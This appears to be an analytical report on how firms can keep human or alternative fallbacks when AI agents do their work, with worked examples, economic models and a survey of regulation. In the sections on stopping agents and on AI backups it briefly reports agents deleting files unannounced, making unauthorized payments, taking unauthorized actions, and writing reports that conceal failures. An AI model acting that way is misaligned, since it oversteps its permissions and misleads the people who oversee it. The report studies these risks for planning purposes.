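The results look good. Ford came first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year earlier. It had last come first 16 years before, according to Stan (2026) in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*. Jim Farley, the chief executive, said that lower warranty and recall costs had saved hundreds of millions of dollars. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year, all 350 cost $70 million a year, so the hiring would pay for itself even if it produced only a modest share of those savings.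 But Ford hasn't shown how much the hiring saved, and executives have an interest in presenting a past mistake as fixed.

Accounts differ on how Ford lost its experts. Ziegler (2026), in *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*, reports that the company laid off about 300 engineers in favour of AI and later rehired them. Cabili cites a BBC report that many of the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge, and some of these may have retired or changed jobs. If Ziegler is right, Ford itself removed the people it could have fallen back on, but if the engineers chose to leave, the case is closer to the retirements that caused concern at nuclear plants.

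In either case, Ford could still find experts willing to work for it. It also had time, because it kept making and selling cars while it rebuilt its quality department. A company whose agents stopped completely would need replacements in much less than three years.

### Four dispatchers where there were forty

Suppose a boiler repair company once had 40 dispatchers, who assigned technicians to 1,000 jobs a day, or 25 per dispatcher. AI agents now do this work, and four dispatchers remain to supervise them. Then the company loses its agents, and nobody knows when they will be back.

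If the four dispatchers return to their old work, they can handle 100 jobs a day, a tenth of the load. That share won't grow while they are too busy to teach anyone. But suppose each of them could instead spend three months training two newcomers. The four become 12 after three months and, if all 12 then train others, 36 after six months. Those 36 could handle 900 jobs a day. The formula for this growth is

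N(t) = N(0) × (1 + m)^(t/r)

where N(0) is the number of competent dispatchers at the start, m is the number of people each one trains at a time, r is the length of the training in months, and t is the number of months since it began. Growth comes in steps, so the formula applies at the end of each round of training. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Dispatchers at the start | Trainees each | Months per round | Dispatchers after six months | Months until there are 40 |
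|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 72 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 36 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 0 | Any number | Any length | 0 | Never |

Cutting the remaining staff from four to one delays full recovery by only three months, but cutting the last person as well makes internal recovery impossible, because nobody is left to teach. The company would then have to hire dispatchers from outside, persuade former employees to return, or have newcomers work out the job from old records, as the Finnish accountants partly did.

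The difficulty of the job matters as much as the number of experienced dispatchers left. If training takes six months instead of three, full recovery takes twice as long. The same formula accounts for dropouts. If half the trainees leave before they can do useful work, each trainer in effect produces one dispatcher instead of two.

These figures are optimistic, since someone who learned the job three months ago is probably a poor teacher. The four remaining dispatchers may also be out of practice. If they joined after the company adopted agents and have never dispatched a job themselves, the company belongs in the bottom row of the table, even though its staff list shows four dispatchers.

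The four also have to choose between working and teaching. If they keep working, they clear 100 jobs a day. If they teach full time, the company clears nothing for three months, after which 12 people can clear 300 a day. Teaching gets more jobs done overall only if the agents are unavailable for more than four and a half months. If half the staff teach in each round while the rest work, the number of dispatchers doubles every three months instead of tripling, and reaches 16 after six months.

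Early in an emergency, managers may not know which kind of outage they have. If they expect the agents back next week, it makes sense to put all four to work on jobs instead of training. If they keep expecting this for six months, the company will still be handling only 100 jobs a day when it could have been handling 900. But a company that clears no jobs for three months may run out of money before anyone finishes training.

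### When the old job no longer exists

The example assumes that the remaining employees can teach the job as it was done before the company adopted agents. After a few years, that job may no longer match the company's business.

A company can change an agent's instructions in an afternoon, without retraining anyone. If it changes its dispatch rules once a week and revises the staff manual once a year, the manual is on average about 26 changes out of date. Some procedures may not be written down. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, and that the details of what an agent did can be scattered across components that change or disappear. Unlike the Finnish firm's program, an agent follows no fixed rules that staff could work out from its past decisions.

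Agents may also exchange work in ways that leave no obvious place for a person. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a personnel agent that processes a new employee and coordinates with other agents that set up computer access and payroll. If the company switches off only the payroll agent, someone has to read what the other two send and reply in a form they accept. The old paper form is no help unless those agents can read it. The company might have to stop all three agents to do payroll by hand.

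The volume of work can grow beyond what people ever handled. Suppose the agents are so cheap that the boiler company expands to 5,000 jobs a day. It would then need 200 dispatchers, five times as many as it ever employed, and its four remaining dispatchers could cover only 2% of the work. At the earlier rate of training, they could train 200 dispatchers in 12 months, only three months longer than it would take to train 40. But the company would also need desks, telephones and managers for a department larger than anyone there has ever run.

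Some of the agents' work can't be done by hand. If agents recalculate every customer's price once an hour, going back to people probably means going back to a fixed price list. When the company estimates how much it could still do without agents, it should count pricing from a fixed list as a different and simpler service.

Companies that use the same model could also lose it at the same time and then try to hire the same experts. Suppose 100 companies like this one lose their agents at once, none has kept a dispatcher, and 200 former dispatchers are willing to return. If only one company had lost its agents, it could easily have hired 40 of them. If the 100 companies share them equally, each gets two and then needs nine months of training to get back to 40.

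In practice, rich companies would outbid the others, which might include hospitals and water companies that need the staff more urgently. Ford had an advantage here because other car makers were not all trying to replace the same systems in the same month.

A shortage like this is still hypothetical. The March and September outages lasted only hours, and companies don't hire dispatchers for so short a time. A shortage would take a longer outage, caused by something such as a vendor's bankruptcy, a court order or a decision to withdraw a model as unsafe. A company planning for the loss of its agents should consider how many of its competitors would be hiring at the same time.

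### The price of switching agents off

Weak fallbacks matter even if the agents never break down, because they make it harder to stop the agents on purpose. Mitchell and colleagues list harms agents can cause, including deleting files without telling anyone, leaking private data and making unauthorized payments. A manager who suspects such harm would ideally stop the agents and investigate.

Suppose the boiler company makes $100 on each job, an investigation takes five days, and leaving misbehaving agents running would lose the company $2 million. Stopping the agents is worthwhile if the chance that they are misbehaving, multiplied by $2 million, is greater than the income lost during the investigation. The table leaves out wages and assumes that the remaining staff can start immediately.

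| Dispatchers available | Income lost in five days | Stop the agents if the chance of misbehaviour is above |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $0 | 0% |
| 20 | $250,000 | 12.5% |
| 4 | $450,000 | 22.5% |
| 0 | $500,000 | 25% |

A company with 40 dispatchers can stop its AI agents whenever managers reasonably suspect harm. If it lets 36 of them go, stopping becomes so expensive that, years later, it makes financial sense to leave the agents running even if there is a one-in-five chance that they are doing serious harm. Careful managers with no illusions about AI could make that decision.

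The threshold rises further if other people bear some of the damage. If half of the $2 million falls on customers, and managers count only the company's own losses, a company with four dispatchers will wait until misbehaviour is 45% likely.

Having four dispatchers rather than none lowers the threshold only slightly, but it is decisive in a long recovery. A small group of experts can rebuild a department over several months but can't cover the agents' work for a week. A company that wants to be able to stop its agents quickly therefore needs more staff than one that only wants to keep the skill.

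All of this is inferred from incentives. Nobody seems to have documented a company that knowingly left harmful agents running because it lacked staff, and such a company would have little reason to publicize it. Developers do sometimes stop their own AI work, as when Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions, which Axios reported on 1 September 2026. But a pause in training mainly delays a future model, and customers can keep using the existing ones, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if the suspect agents ran its payroll and answered its phones.

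The cyberattack on Norsk Hydro is a closer comparison. Disconnecting the whole network must have been an easier decision because most of the factories could keep running without it.

Managers can often restrict their agents instead of stopping them completely. They could block an agent from making payments but let it keep dispatching, or require a person to approve anything above a certain value. Such limits help if managers know roughly what is wrong, but much less if they suspect the underlying model, because every agent built on it may have the same fault.

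### AI as a backup for AI

Companies could instead back up their agents with other AI, which would be far cheaper than employing 36 extra dispatchers. The obvious choice is a second vendor, and some companies already pay several AI providers for this reason. However, eWeek pointed out that this does little good if several services fail together.

Independent failures would very rarely overlap. Suppose three vendors fail independently and each is unavailable 0.5% of the time, about 44 hours a year. Any given pair would be down together for about 13 minutes a year, and all three for about four seconds. An hour-long failure of all three would happen about once in 900 years. The September incident could still have been a coincidence, and degraded service is less serious than a complete stop, but the incident is a good reason to doubt that these vendors fail independently.

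The Claude and Grok outages may have had a common cause. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 300 megawatts. Engadget reported that SpaceXAI apologized in September to unnamed "impacted compute partners". Customers who paid for both models, so that each could serve as a backup for the other, may have been relying partly on the same site. But Anthropic had not confirmed a link with the Memphis outage, and OpenAI's routing error may have been unrelated.

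A second vendor is still worth having, because most outages affect only one vendor. It would probably have covered the ten hours of trouble in March. The company has to connect its systems to the second model beforehand and test its instructions on that model, since two models may respond differently to the same wording. Otherwise, staff will have to set up a new system during an emergency.

Running two models in separate data centres also doesn't prevent them from making the same mistake. Reid and colleagues call it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, much as one flight plan stopped both of British air traffic control's computers. A company can look for shared weaknesses by testing both models on the same difficult cases and comparing their errors, but this misses any weakness that nobody thought to test for.

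An older model from the same vendor gives less protection against an outage. Cornelißen notes that in September, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 failed along with the newest Claude models. Older versions are more useful if a new one behaves badly, because the company can return to software it already knows, as long as the vendor still offers it.

A model that runs on the company's own computers is more independent. It can work while every vendor is offline, and no vendor can withdraw it without notice. It may be less capable, but a fallback doesn't have to match the main system. If it could dispatch 600 of the boiler company's 1,000 jobs a day, that would be six times as many as four dispatchers could handle in the first week.

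The local model has weaknesses too. The company needs hardware that sits idle most of the time and someone who knows how to start the system. Unless the model runs on a separate network, it will also stop if a cyberattack forces the company to shut down its main network. It can also develop a dormant failure, for example if a change to other software leaves it unable to read the list of jobs. Sending it 50 jobs a day in normal times would reveal most such faults, but not whether it can handle 600.

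Agents can also repair other agents. This is probably the fastest way to fix routine faults, because an agent can read thousands of log entries, restart a stuck program and restore an earlier version before an engineer reaches the office. But the September outages also hit Claude Code and Codex, the tools that many programmers would have used to find a fault. A repair agent that runs on the same model or in the same data centre as the agents it repairs can fail with them. Facebook's engineers had a similar problem in 2021, when the company's network failure disrupted their repair tools.

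A repair agent may also wrongly accept another agent's work. Reid and colleagues warn of "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking independently. Suppose two agents each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If half of each agent's misses come from a shared weakness, about 5% do. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents sometimes produce reports that conceal failures, so a second agent that reads only the first one's report may miss them too.

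The table compares these backups in four kinds of emergency.

| Backup | One vendor fails | Several vendors fail | Company shuts its own network | Company distrusts its agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second vendor | Works | May fail too | Fails | Works if the second model lacks the fault |
| Older model, same vendor | Sometimes works | May fail too | Fails | Works if the fault is new |
| Local model | Works | Works | Needs a separate network | Works if it lacks the fault |
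| Repair agent | Needs another vendor or a local model | Needs a local model | Needs a separate network | Doubtful |
| Four dispatchers | A tenth of the work | A tenth | A tenth, with printed job details | A tenth |

The four dispatchers do the least work in most of these emergencies, but they can keep working in all of them. They and a local model are more useful together than either is alone. If the model handles 600 jobs a day, the company keeps much of its income, and the dispatchers no longer have to choose between clearing jobs and training people. They could have 36 dispatchers ready in six months if they can still do the job well enough to teach it and to notice when the model sends a technician to the wrong house.

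## Proposals for keeping a human fallback alongside AI

The boiler company pays every day for its four dispatchers and its local model, and it may never need either. A manager who looks only at the accounts could reasonably cut both. Economists have begun to model that decision, and researchers and governments have proposed ways to change it.

### Why a firm may let its fallback lapse

Suppose an AI system fails 5% of the time. When it does, staff who practise can produce 0.6 units of output by hand, and staff who don't can produce 0.3. Practice therefore adds 0.3 units of output during a failure, or an average of 0.015 units per period. If practice reduces output by 0.02 units per period, the firm is better off without it unless the failure rate is above about 6.7%.

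But when the AI fails, the firm loses the full 0.3, which is 20 times the average loss that justified the decision. A firm with plenty of cash can absorb that, while a weaker one might not survive it.

The calculation also leaves out the effects on everyone but the firm. If practice would save customers more than 0.1 units in each failure, its combined benefit to the firm and its customers would exceed its cost, but the firm would still save money by dropping it.

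An average failure rate also doesn't show how long each failure lasts. An AI that is down 5% of the time could fail for 72 minutes every day or for 18 days in a row once a year. Staff who step in every day stay in practice, but those who face one long outage may be rusty when it starts. Gan and Gan compare short and long interruptions in a model of an organization whose automated checker is unavailable 20% of the time. In the model, the organization starts to invest in human skill once it bears 3.4% of the harm from errors if interruptions are long, or 6.1% if they are short.

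### How much practice a firm would pay for

The first example treats skill as something a firm either keeps or loses. Singh and colleagues instead model a firm that employs a worker alongside an AI system for two periods, with the worker's skill rising and falling with use. Capability (α) is the share of tasks the AI completes correctly when it is working, and skill (s) is the share the worker completes correctly without it. The AI fails with probability π, and the worker then does the job alone. The firm chooses engagement (h), the share of the work that goes through the worker, from 0 to 1.

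The worker is less capable than the AI, so engagement lowers output while the AI is working. In return, it affects the worker's skill in the next period:

next skill = s + (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

Let γ be how fast skill erodes when the AI does the work, φ how fast an engaged worker learns, and π how often the AI fails. Skill holds steady when the share of work the worker engages in equals γ/(φπ + γ). In the paper's worked example, γ is 0.3 and φ is 0.5. To maintain the same skill level, the worker has to be involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but they quantify Bainbridge's irony that better automation makes skill harder to maintain.

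Singh and colleagues first consider a worker who cannot leave. In the first period, the firm aims for a target level of skill, beyond which a better fallback isn't worth the higher wages. It fully engages workers far below the target, partly engages those near it, and lets the skills of the best workers fade. The weakest workers get the most practice because they learn fastest and cost less to employ. In the second and final period, the firm gives all the work to the AI because it no longer needs to prepare for the future.

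In the worked example, the AI's first-period capability is 0.5 and the firm's target for its workers is about 0.25. The firm therefore accepts a fallback about half as good as the AI, even though it expects the AI to fail 35% of the time in the second period.

A small improvement in reliability can end the practice altogether. With the same numbers, a worker with a skill of 0.25 is involved in about 60% of the work in the first period if the firm expects the AI to fail 35% of the time, but in none of it if the firm expects 34%. The drop is sudden because wages in this example rise almost in proportion to skill, and a real firm would probably respond more gradually. More generally in the model, greater future reliability never increases practice for a worker who can't leave. Greater future capability doesn't affect practice, because it raises output only when the AI is working, and the firm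 doesn't need its fallback then.

### When workers can leave

Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. Both pay the same wage for the same skill, so they compete for workers by offering jobs that build skill. This gives firms another reason to provide practice, especially to workers already close to the AI's level, whose future pay rises most with extra skill. Practice can therefore shift from the weakest workers to the strongest. In this version, a more capable AI can also increase practice, because workers have more to learn from it.

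However, workers take their skill with them when they leave. If workers care little about skill when choosing a job, firms provide less practice than they would if workers couldn't leave. If workers care a lot, firms may provide more practice, or one of the two identical firms may train workers while the other hires from the shared pool. The second firm would then have a fallback only as long as the first kept training people.

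The model explains why a firm might let skill fade, but it is less useful for planning. It assumes that workers at or above the AI's level never lose skill, which doesn't fit the evidence from pilots. It also assumes that workers don't teach one another, so it leaves out the damage a firm does when it lets its last experienced employee go. The researchers have not tested it against data from real firms.

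### When other work depends on the AI

A firm's failure can also stop work elsewhere. The economic model that captures this best is in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). It treats the economy as a fixed set of tasks that depend on one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. If every task but one were infinitely productive, total output would only equal the output of that one.

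The result depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, one task cannot replace another at all. Suppose that a group of tasks accounts for a share s of output, and that its productivity is multiplied by m while the people and machines assigned to each task stay the same. Their production function then gives:

new output ÷ old output = [(1 − s) + s × m^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

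The table applies this to tasks worth 1% of output. The last column shows what happens if people can take over those tasks at half the usual rate.

| Elasticity | Tenfold gain | Tenfold loss | Half-speed fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.3% | −2.3% | −0.7% |
| 0.5 | +0.9% | −8% | −1.0% |
| 0.3 | +0.4% | −39% | −1.7% |
| 0.2 | +0.3% | −68% | −3.4% |

When elasticity is low, a tenfold gain in 1% of the work raises output little because the other 99% still limits it, but a tenfold loss in that 1% cuts output sharply because those tasks become the bottleneck. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, attributes an estimate of a 68% fall in output to Jones and Tonetti. The formula gives that figure at an elasticity of 0.2, but the fall is 39% at 0.3, the baseline in the March 2026 version of their paper.

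Either outcome would be catastrophic, but both figures are probably much too high for an ordinary outage. The calculation assumes that every task is essential and that nobody moves from other work to help. It also leaves out stocks of finished goods and the possibility of waiting. When the British flight-plan system failed, many passengers travelled later. The model is better suited to an outage that lasts a month than to one that lasts a morning.

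Jones and Tonetti also assume that once machines take over a task, it never returns to people. That is reasonable in a study of growth over decades, but it rules out a manual fallback. At an elasticity of 0.3, if people can still do those tasks at half the usual rate, output falls by less than 2% instead of 39%. A modest fallback could be worth far more to the economy than to the firm that pays for it.

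Recent failures show the effects of dependence on automated systems on a smaller scale. Neely describes how a router at one radio facility in Arkansas flooded the American aviation network with data in November 2026, which led to a nationwide halt to departures. Days later, the system that calculates weight and balance for Delta's aircraft failed, and more than 1,000 flights were late while crews used manual workarounds. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone could exploit such dependence deliberately, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

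### Liability, and insurers that inspect

One proposal is to make firms pay for the harm their failures cause. In the first example, practice saved the firm an average of 0.015 units and cost 0.02. If the firm also had to compensate customers for 0.2 units of avoidable loss in each failure, practice would save it an average of 0.025 units, more than it cost. But liability works only if customers can prove their losses and the firm can afford to pay.

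Insurance can cover the damages a firm owes when it misses an AI's mistake, but it may also remove the firm's incentive to keep its staff practised. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) examines this problem for professional firms such as auditors and radiologists. When AI writes fluent reports, clients can't tell from a report whether anyone at the firm could have caught the AI's mistakes. A firm with practised staff can show its confidence by promising to pay damages if a mistake gets through. The same promise costs more for a firm whose staff are out of practice, because it will have to pay more often.

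Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake in 2% of jobs. Half the firms in the market are practised and catch 90% of these mistakes, while the rest are rusty and catch 40%. Each firm can pledge €100,000 of its own on a job and buy another €900,000 of cover from an insurer that charges only what it expects to pay out. Clients can always prove a mistake.

| Pledge on one job | Expected cost to a practised firm | Expected cost to a rusty firm |
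|---|---|---|
| €100,000 of its own money | €200 | €1,200 |
| €1 million, insurer doesn't inspect | €6,500 | €7,500 |
| €1 million, insurer inspects | €2,000 | €12,000 |

The pledge distinguishes the two firms if clients pay an extra fee that covers the practised firm's cost but not the rusty firm's. If the practised firm backs the pledge with only its own money, that fee must be between €200 and €1,200. An insurer that doesn't inspect the firms charges both the same premium, which moves the range up but leaves it €1,000 wide. If the insurer inspects the firms and charges each according to its skill, the range is ten times as wide.

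Bauer therefore argues that more insurance cover won't by itself help clients identify firms that have kept their skills. Inspection also restores the incentive to practise. With a €1 million pledge, practised staff save the firm €10,000 per job if the insurer inspects, but only €1,000 if it doesn't.

An insurer could check training logs, staff rosters and records of drills. The checks cost money, and the insurer may do too few of them because much of the benefit goes to clients. If the results become public, clients may no longer need the pledge, which would suit them but remove the firm's reason to offer it.

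Bauer reports that insurers began selling dedicated AI liability policies in 2025 and 2026, with limits in the tens of millions, while some general policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. The argument for inspection is still theoretical, and Bauer works for a compliance company that might benefit from more audits. The argument is also about staff who catch an AI's mistakes, and they may still be unable to run the whole operation without it, so to insure against an outage, an insurer would need to watch a team work with the AI switched off.

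### Reserving practice for people

A firm can instead set aside some work or training time to keep people in practice. Singh and colleagues list several ways employers do this, including requiring staff to handle a minimum number of cases before getting access to AI, or to record their own judgement before consulting it. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. Such rules cost firms little, but framing a problem gives little practice in solving it.

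Gan and Gan try to calculate how much skill an organization should hold in reserve. In their example, people and an automated checker look for errors together. An organization with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but it no longer finds routine practice worthwhile, so its staff catch only 21.5% when the checker first fails. An organization with a weaker checker catches 86.8% while the checker works, but its staff have kept practicing and still catch 75% when it fails.

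The first organization starts retraining at once, and after ten periods its staff are only six percentage points behind. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much harm the missed errors do in the meantime. An organization could instead require that its staff always be able to catch at least half of all errors. Gan and Gan estimate that this would raise the combined cost of errors and upkeep by about 15% for an organization using the best checker. They estimate no increase for organizations using the two weaker checkers, which would already meet the requirement.

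The reserve also has to last until newly trained people are ready. In another of their examples, a team loses 10% of its capability each period, and training takes four periods to have any effect. The team has to start 37% above the required level to avoid falling below it before then. An organization that needs ten capable people throughout an outage should therefore have nearly 14 when the outage begins.

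Staff can also flag work more readily during an outage. In the illustration, they normally flag 5% of good work as faulty. If they accept a false-alarm rate of 20% when the checker fails, they catch 50.6% of real errors instead of 21.5%, with no extra training. This would suit a team that approves payments, since it can hold a doubtful one for a day. It would not help an overloaded emergency room, where every false alarm takes time from another patient.

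Gan and Gan want organizations to test staff on work with known errors, with and without the checker. Their numbers come from a model, and nobody has yet followed an organization through such a programme, so it is still unknown how large the human reserve should be. Testing would at least show whether the people listed as reviewers can still do the job, so that organizations don't have to assume it.

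The boiler company could train staff who normally do other work as reserve dispatchers. If 36 of them each spent 56 hours a quarter dispatching by hand, their time would add up to just under four full-time positions, or about $233,000 a year at $60,000 each. Employing 36 extra dispatchers full time would cost $2.16 million. If the reserve staff worked at three-quarters of a dispatcher's usual speed, they could handle 675 jobs a day, worth $67,500 at $100 each. The reserve would pay for itself if the company needed it for about three and a half days a year, although the staff's normal work would stop on those days.

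### What the rules require

The 56 hours in that example come from nuclear power, which has one of the clearest practice rules. Gan and Gan report that an American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and rehearse certain abnormal events. The shifts take up about 11% of a full-time worker's hours, but they add little work for people who would be running the reactor anyway.

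Guidance written for AI is much looser. In December 2025, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and agencies in several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control equipment such as pumps and generators. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They advise infrastructure operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to make sure AI systems can fail safely. The guidance is voluntary, so each operator decides whether to test its staff and how much to spend.

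Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has legally required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support their critical or important functions. Each plan must set out how the firm would move the service to another provider or bring it in-house without disrupting its business. Firms must document these plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. Most must also test their technology continuity plans at least once a year, and financial supervisors can check that they do.

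A bank could satisfy these rules by switching from one AI vendor to another, even if nobody there could do the work by hand. A supervisor could also test for this by asking for one exercise a year with every outside model switched off. If 50 people took part for a day at €400 each, the exercise would cost €20,000 in staff time and might delay service to customers.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing human skill, but requires less preparation. Companies must design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee and stop them. Organizations that use these systems must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan point out, the act does not specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it.

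The act allows makers of high-risk systems to achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but it does not require those plans. An employer could therefore have a working stop button and a person trained to press it, but nobody able to screen applicants once the system is off.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it asks for | Who tests work without the automation |
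|---|---|---|---|
| American reactor licence rules | Reactor operators | Shifts every quarter and annual rehearsals | Examiners, but for plant operation rather than AI |
| December 2025 guidance | Infrastructure operators | Voluntary steps to keep skills and fail safely | Each operator, if it chooses |
| EU financial resilience act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Exit and continuity plans | Firms test their plans, which need not involve manual work |
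| EU AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk AI | Competent oversight and a way to stop; backup optional | Nobody specifically |

A rule about results would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. A regulator could require a hospital or water company to show that it can deliver half of its normal service within a day of losing its AI, and keep that up for a month. The organization could then choose between hand work, a local model and a simpler service. The rule would need a separate test of hand work if the regulator was worried about a fault that all AI models might share. Passing a test would not guarantee that the fallback works, since some power plants have passed black-start tests and then failed in a real emergency.

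### When a fallback isn't worth keeping

Requiring a manual fallback for everything would waste money and could do harm. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organization with the better checker and no routine practice still catches more errors overall unless its checker is down about 19% of the time. If each missed error does the same modest harm, that organization has made the better choice. The other organization's choice is better if errors during an outage are much more dangerous, for instance because an attacker caused the outage to get something past the staff.

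Practice can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose doctors find growths in 30% of patients when they use AI and 25% when they don't. For every 100 examinations they do without AI to stay in practice, about five patients go home with a growth that the doctors would otherwise have found. Hospitals would need a good reason to ask patients to accept that, and should use recorded cases or simulators as far as these preserve the skill. The objection is weaker for the boiler company, where a dispatcher practising without AI might send a technician on a longer route.

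Paying people to practise a task makes little sense if the task can wait. If an AI that writes a monthly marketing report fails for two weeks, for example, the firm can send the report late. Other work costs too much to do by hand, which is why British air traffic control decided not to employ extra typists. A firm can also rely on outsiders if it knows that they have kept the skill and won't be helping all its competitors at the same time.

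A fallback can also be more valuable in some seasons than in others. A week's delay in repairs could leave elderly customers without heating in January, but in July the boiler company might put off most repairs for that long and lose little except income. The company might therefore have only a few dispatchers keep their skills up over the summer and call in its reserve for refresher training every autumn.
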